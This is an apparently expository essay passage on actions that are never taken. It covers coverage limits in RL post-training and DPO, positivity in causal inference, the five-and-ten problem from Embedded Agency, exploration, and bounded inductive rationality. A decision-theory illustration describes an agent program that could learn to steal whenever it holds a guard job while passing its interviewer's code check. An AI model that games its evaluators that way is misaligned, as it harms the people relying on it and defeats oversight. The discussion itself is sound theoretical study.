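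These models use a softmax, so no response has a probability of exactly zero unless the sampling settings exclude it. Positivity therefore holds, but this helps little in practice. A response with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million samples. Even an ordinary response can be this unlikely. If it has 200 words and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.7 in a billion.

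Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, and neither did models first trained to avoid the quotation. The first two models also differed in size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. A response with a probability of 0.5% should appear about five times in 1,000 samples, so the number of samples per step probably matters too.

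The same study found that models could learn responses they initially had almost no chance of producing if the reward gave partial credit, such as for text that resembled the quotation. Partial credit makes slightly better attempts more common, and these make still better attempts possible. The model eventually produces the target response and receives a reward for it, so the value of that response no longer has to be estimated without data.

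Training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the version that Clay and colleagues describe, the model maximizes the average of $r/c$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, where $r$ is the reward and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/c}.$$

Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and $c=0.1$. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the good response by about 22,000. This raises a base probability of 1% to 99.5%, but a base probability of one in a billion to only about one in 45,000, even with unlimited samples.

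Training can also reduce coverage. In the 1% case, it makes every other response about 220 times rarer, including any that would be useful for a later task. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) examines what it calls coverage collapse and which algorithms make the best use of the base model. According to the paper, earlier theory largely neglected the second question.

### How much the base model has to contain

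*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a pre-trained model $\hat\pi$ covers good responses. If $\pi_D$ is the distribution of high-quality responses, the coverage profile is

$$P_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

The ratio is an importance weight with the pre-trained model as the logging policy. Suppose a prompt has ten good responses, each with a probability of 0.1 in the high-quality data and 0.0001 in the model. The ratio is 1,000, and the model needs about 1,000 samples on average to produce any of the ten. The paper proves that good coverage in this sense is necessary for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed, where the method generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

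This helps explain a common finding that *Primitives and Paths* (2026) discusses. Models do better after reinforcement learning when they get only a few attempts at a problem, but their base models often catch up when both get many. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. One interpretation is that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. But a model that gives every response a positive probability will eventually solve any problem by chance, so how many attempts it needs is more informative than whether it catches up.

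*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only final outcomes earn rewards, any training method needs, in the worst case, exponentially many scored responses to improve much on the base model. For example, if a task has 30 yes-or-no steps and only one complete sequence earns a reward, a model that guesses at each step would need about a billion attempts on average to find it. Many real tasks, however, have easier versions or intermediate results that can be rewarded.

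Preference training can have a different gap. In direct preference optimization (DPO), people or models compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The data are usually fixed. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the data say only that the first is better than the second. The training objective depends on the ratio between those two:

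| | First response | Second response | Third response, never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Possible result 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Possible result 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

Both results make the first response ten times as likely as the second, so the objective scores the two results equally. In the second result, the model usually gives a response that nobody has evaluated. Which result occurs depends on the network and the training procedure. Clay and colleagues cite evidence that methods like DPO tend to favour responses that were already likely in the base model. Sampling new responses during training and comparing those too would reveal the problem in the second result.

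### What the estimate is evidence of

An agent's estimate for an action that was never taken looks the same as one based on thousands of records, since both are numbers from the same table or network. Retraining the agent on the same data with different starting values, penalties or models can reveal which estimates lack data, because those may change between versions. This doesn't work if every version relies on the same assumption.

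Until the agent tries the action, its estimate therefore reflects the learner's assumptions. Some assumptions have good support, such as a known mechanism or another hospital's records, and the estimate is as reliable as that support. The agent's own behaviour adds no support. If the clinic's doctors have avoided treating group B for 20 years because they expect harm, those 20 years are not further evidence of harm. In world 2, treating one patient would show the doctors their mistake, because all patients in the group respond alike.

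## How does a never-taken action differ from a logically impossible one?

An agent can also rule out an action by reasoning about itself. Suppose it always picks the option with the higher expected utility, and option 1 is better than option 2. An agent that knows this can conclude that it will not pick option 2, so $P(D=2)=0$. Some theories value an option by the utility $U$ one would expect on learning that one had picked it, which here is

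$$E[U\mid D=2]=\frac{E[U\,\mathbf 1\{D=2\}]}{P(D=2)}=\frac00.$$

Standardization failed in the empty clinic because of the same 0/0. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, raises the problem for evidential decision theory, which is what philosophers call this way of valuing options. One reply is that nobody is perfectly rational, so every option has some chance of being chosen. Pruss is not entirely satisfied with this reply, because someone choosing between a doughnut and a year of torture may have no chance of choosing the torture, and we still want to call the choice rational.

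### What a probability of zero leaves open

For any state of the world $S$, the product rule of probability gives

$$P(S\text{ and }D=2)=P(S\mid D=2)\,P(D=2).$$

If $P(D=2)=0$, both sides are zero whatever $P(S\mid D=2)$ is, so the rule allows any value. Hájek (2003) argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that one value can still be correct. In his example, an infinitely thin dart lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. It has probability zero of landing on exactly ¼ or ¾, but given that it lands on one of them, the probability that it lands on ¼ is surely ½. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is more basic than unconditional probability, and that the ratio constrains it only when the denominator is above zero.

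In the dart example, symmetry supplies the missing value. No symmetry fixes how patients in group B would respond to treatment.

Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* explains that decision theory needs probabilities conditional on every action the agent might take. It suggests that these actions may be part of the background against which we assign probabilities, rather than events with probabilities of their own. Potential outcomes are similar in that the action in $E[Y(1)]$ is a label, so this mean can have a value even if $P(D=1)=0$. In evidential decision theory, however, the value of an option is a conditional expectation, so the option has no value to compare if that expectation is undefined.

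### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a case where an agent's reasoning about itself leads to a bad choice. The agent can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It is a computer program with access to its own code and to the rule that pays it whatever it takes. Let $A$ be the amount it takes and $U$ the amount it receives. The program works as follows:

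1. Search for proofs of statements of the form "if $A=5$ then $U=x$, and if $A=10$ then $U=y$", where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof with $x>y$, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

This looks sensible, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. This happens because "if P then Q" in ordinary logic is a material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P is false, the conditional is true, whatever Q is.

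Suppose the statement "if $A=5$ then $U=5$, and if $A=10$ then $U=0$" has a proof. The agent's search then finds a proof with $x>y$, and the agent takes the five. It receives \$5, so the first half of the statement is true. It does not take the ten, so the second half is also true. The statement is therefore true if it has a proof.

The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning too. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement. So a proof exists, the search finds it, and the agent takes the five.

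| Statement | If the agent takes the five | If the agent takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| If $A=10$ then $U=0$ | True | False |
| If $A=10$ then $U=10$ | True | True |

Both statements are true of an agent that takes the five, so the agent can't use them to work out what the ten is worth. This is the logical counterpart of a conditional expectation that could have any value.

Thinking for longer does not help, because a longer search still finds the misleading proof. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and takes whichever option the first proof supports. This agent takes the ten in this simple case because the correct proof is very short, but the misleading proof can be the shorter one if the payment rule is harder to predict. Making the agent only 95% sure that it faces this problem usually does not help either, because the same proof can still apply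 to the case where it does.

Material conditionals cause no trouble if the agent regards every option as open. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, gives the example of Bob, who wants a hot shower and believes the left tap is hot and the right tap cold. Bob thinks he might turn either tap, so he considers a possibility where he turns the left one, and there "if I turn the left tap, the water will be cold" is false. If he were certain that he would turn the right tap, he would have to accept both that conditional and "if I turn the left tap, the water will be hot."

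Bonanno assumes that Bob considers every action possible, which is positivity for beliefs. One philosophical thesis is that a person who is still deciding gives none of the options a probability of 0 or 1, but *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* calls it false. Some philosophers go further and say that a deliberating agent can't assign any probabilities to its options. Hájek disputes this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

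### What the two cases do not share

The doctors who never treat group B and the agent that never takes the ten both avoid an option because of a pessimistic belief. In world 2, where treatment would help group B, the doctors' belief is false, and avoiding the treatment can't change how patients would respond to it. The agent believes that it gets nothing if it takes the ten, which is true as a material conditional because the agent takes the five.

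The doctors also lack a fact about the world. Another hospital may treat such patients, similar patients may provide some evidence, and the outcome scale bounds the possible results. More data about payments would not help the agent in the five-and-ten problem, because the payment rule already implies that a program that takes the ten receives \$10. The agent's difficulty is how to use this rule after proving that it is not such a program.

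Both kinds of impossibility can occur together. Suppose the clinic uses a program that recommends treatment if and only if a patient is in group A. The program then logically cannot recommend treatment for a patient in group B. But that patient's potential outcome $Y(1)$ is the same as before, because it describes how the patient would respond to treatment, whatever the program recommends. A doctor with a different rule could treat the patient and observe it.

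Whether an action was possible also depends on what we hold fixed. In a trial, a computer may assign treatments using a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed. Given the seed and a patient's place in the list, the treatment the patient did not receive has probability zero. Positivity still holds because it conditions only on the covariates, and the analyst does not need to adjust for a seed unrelated to the outcomes. In the proof in the five-and-ten problem, the agent's entire program is fixed, so its action cannot vary.

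If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past fixes every choice in this way. Standard theories of counterfactuals then imply that, if you had chosen differently, either a law of nature would have been broken or the universe would have started differently. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) offers a theory that avoids both conclusions, but a reply, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, challenges it. Trials don't need to resolve this question, since they compare patients who received different treatments.

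### When the potential outcome is itself in dispute

Some actions lie between these two cases because it is unclear whether the potential outcome exists. The pregnancy example from Zivich and colleagues includes people who cannot become pregnant. Pregnancy might involve a donated egg for someone past menopause, or a transplant and years of drugs for someone born without a uterus. Each route could affect the heart differently, so "the outcome under pregnancy" has no single meaning until we specify the route.

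The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin summed up one response in the motto "no causation without manipulation". On this view, we should speak of an action's effect only if we can describe how someone could carry out the action. Critics answer that the moon causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. They say a good model of the mechanism can define an effect even if no experiment could measure it.

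The dispute affects whether bounds are meaningful. An analyst could assume that each missing outcome lies between 0 and 1 and report a range for the whole population. This makes sense only if each person has an unknown outcome under pregnancy. Otherwise, the range contains no true value, and the analyst should choose a different question.

Potential outcomes can be controversial even for feasible actions, because the framework assumes that each unit has one definite outcome under each action. Lin (2024) connects this assumption to a disputed principle called Conditional Excluded Middle. Under this principle, a coin that nobody tossed either would have landed heads if tossed or would not have. Lin starts with an argument for the principle on the grounds that a successful theory of causal inference seems to need it. An average outcome may need only a weaker assumption, such as that the coin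 would have had a 50% chance of landing heads.

An outcome can be clearly defined even when the assumption needed to estimate it is not. Gasparollo and Stensrud show this for people who join a study too late to be observed for two periods. Exchangeability requires that, among people with the same entry date and history, remaining under observation is unrelated to survival. But none of these late entrants remains under observation, so one of the two groups being compared is empty. Gasparollo and Stensrud call the assumption ill-posed. One could also call it trivially true, like the statement about the ten-dollar bill, but that would not make it more useful.

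### Does exploration solve the problem?

If an agent sometimes acts at random, every conditional expectation is defined. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration. It works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. A rule that makes the agent switch actions whenever it is too sure of its choice can keep exploration unpredictable. Adding exploration produces a new program that can take either bill in the five-and-ten problem. If it faces the problem repeatedly, it will sometimes take the ten and learn that it receives \$10.

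Accidental errors are a poor substitute for deliberate randomization. In another example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path would be worth 10 to a working agent, but a damaged agent averages −20. The agent goes right only when damaged, so the damage is a confounder, and the expected utility given that the agent goes right is −20.

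Making the damage rarer does not change this figure. Pruss suggests that we could probably understand perfect rationality as the limit of agents that make fewer and fewer mistakes, but the value of an option in that limit depends on what causes the mistakes.

Deliberate randomization removes this confounding, but it can still mislead if other people respond to the agent's policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the job is worth 10, stealing adds 6, and the interviewer hires any applicant whose program steals with a probability of at most 5%.

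| Applicant's policy | Gets the job? | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never steal | Yes | 10 |
| Steal at random 2% of the time | Yes | 10.12 |
| Always steal | No | 0 |

Over 10,000 jobs, the exploring applicant steals about 200 times. The average reward is 16 when it steals and 10 when it does not, so stealing looks better. To evaluate "always steal", IPS gives each theft a weight of $1/0.02=50$ and estimates

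$$\frac{200\times50\times16}{10{,}000}=16.$$

The true value is 0. Every action has support and the random choice rules out confounding, but consistency fails. The interviewer treats a theft by a program that rarely steals and a theft by one that always steals as different actions, and the log contains only the first kind. More exploration at the same rate would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. To learn what happens to a program that always steals, the applicant would have to apply with one, so the applicant needs support for policies as well as for actions.

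### Testing promises instead of counterfactuals

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what an untaken option would have paid. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and the theory defines a reward only for the option it takes. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two requirements:

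- In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem in every round, with \$10 counting as a reward of 1 and \$5 as 0.5. The agent must test the hypothesis "take the \$10 and get 1" even if it has a proof that taking the \$10 yields nothing. The hypothesis is correct in every test, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, the agent must estimate a reward of 1, and because it can't overestimate on average, it has to take the \$10 in almost every round.

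The theory also covers a problem where standard decision theory contradicts itself. One option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in that round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the safe option would expect 1 from the risky one and switch to it, while an agent that knew it would choose the risky option would switch to the safe one. Under the new theory, the agent learns to choose the safe option almost always. If it tests the risky option in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs 14 tests in the first 10,000 rounds and loses a total reward of 7.

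A common alternative is to minimize regret, which compares the agent's total reward with what the best single option would have yielded. Calculating regret requires a value for the option not taken. If the agent chooses the safe option in a share $f$ of rounds, it averages a reward of $f/2$ per round. Always choosing the safe option would have yielded ½ per round, and by the rule above, always choosing the risky one would have yielded $f$.

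| Share of safe choices | Average reward | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent with the least regret earns half as much as the one that always plays safe. Oesterheld and colleagues object to regret minimization for this kind of reason. An agent with a private source of random numbers can avoid the regret, but they find it implausible that rationality requires randomizing.

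They also use an auction to prove that such agents can exist. In each round the hypotheses bid for control, and the highest bidder pays its promised reward and receives the actual one. A hypothesis can't bid more than it has earned, so those that promise too much run out of money. Small, shrinking allowances let them bid again occasionally.

The theory can also give sensible values to bets on facts that are logically fixed but too hard to calculate. Suppose the agent can bet on a remote binary digit of π. If it can't predict such digits better than chance, it learns to value the bet at 0.5. It can learn this from its record on many similar bets, much as an analyst learns from similar patients.

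These guarantees hold only in the long run, so they do not help an agent that faces a choice once. The theory also considers only the reward in the current round. If an interviewer judges guards by their past thefts, an agent of this kind could learn to steal whenever it has the job, even though it loses later jobs as a result. If the interviewer can predict each theft in advance, the agent is not hired even when it plans to steal only as a test, so it learns to be honest.

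### Is causal intervention enough?

Some people think the five-and-ten problem has a simple solution. According to a comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, the problem arises because the agent uses a logical "if" where it needs a counterfactual one. In the online post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, the agent makes this change by considering a copy of itself that it has altered to take the ten in this situation, instead of asking what follows if its own program takes the ten. The payment rule gives this copy \$10, and it gives a copy that takes the five \$5. Both facts are easy to prove, and neither conflicts with what the original program does.

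With potential outcomes, the analyst changes the action, leaves the rest of the world unchanged and calculates the result. This method solves the five-and-ten problem because the payment depends only on the action.

The method is less convincing when others can read the agent's code. The post gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The opponent cooperates only if its own cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. Neither an altered copy of the agent that always cooperates nor one that always defects meets this condition, so the agent expects the opponent to defect in either case, and defects too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents of their kind can learn to cooperate in this game, although they aren't guaranteed to.

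Even with causal models, someone has to decide where to intervene. *Decision theory*, a post about the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, finds at least three plausible ways to represent an agent's possible choices. In the security guard example, the value of stealing depends on where we intervene. It is 16 if we change only the guard's action after the interview, and 0 if we change the program that the interviewer reads.

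Demski and Garrabrant accept that the right answer is often easy to see from outside, because someone who describes a decision problem has already separated the agent from its surroundings and can imagine a different agent in its place. They want to know how an agent could make that separation while being part of the world it is reasoning about. People seem to manage it, since hardly anyone has trouble taking the ten dollars, but Demski and Garrabrant say we do not yet understand how.
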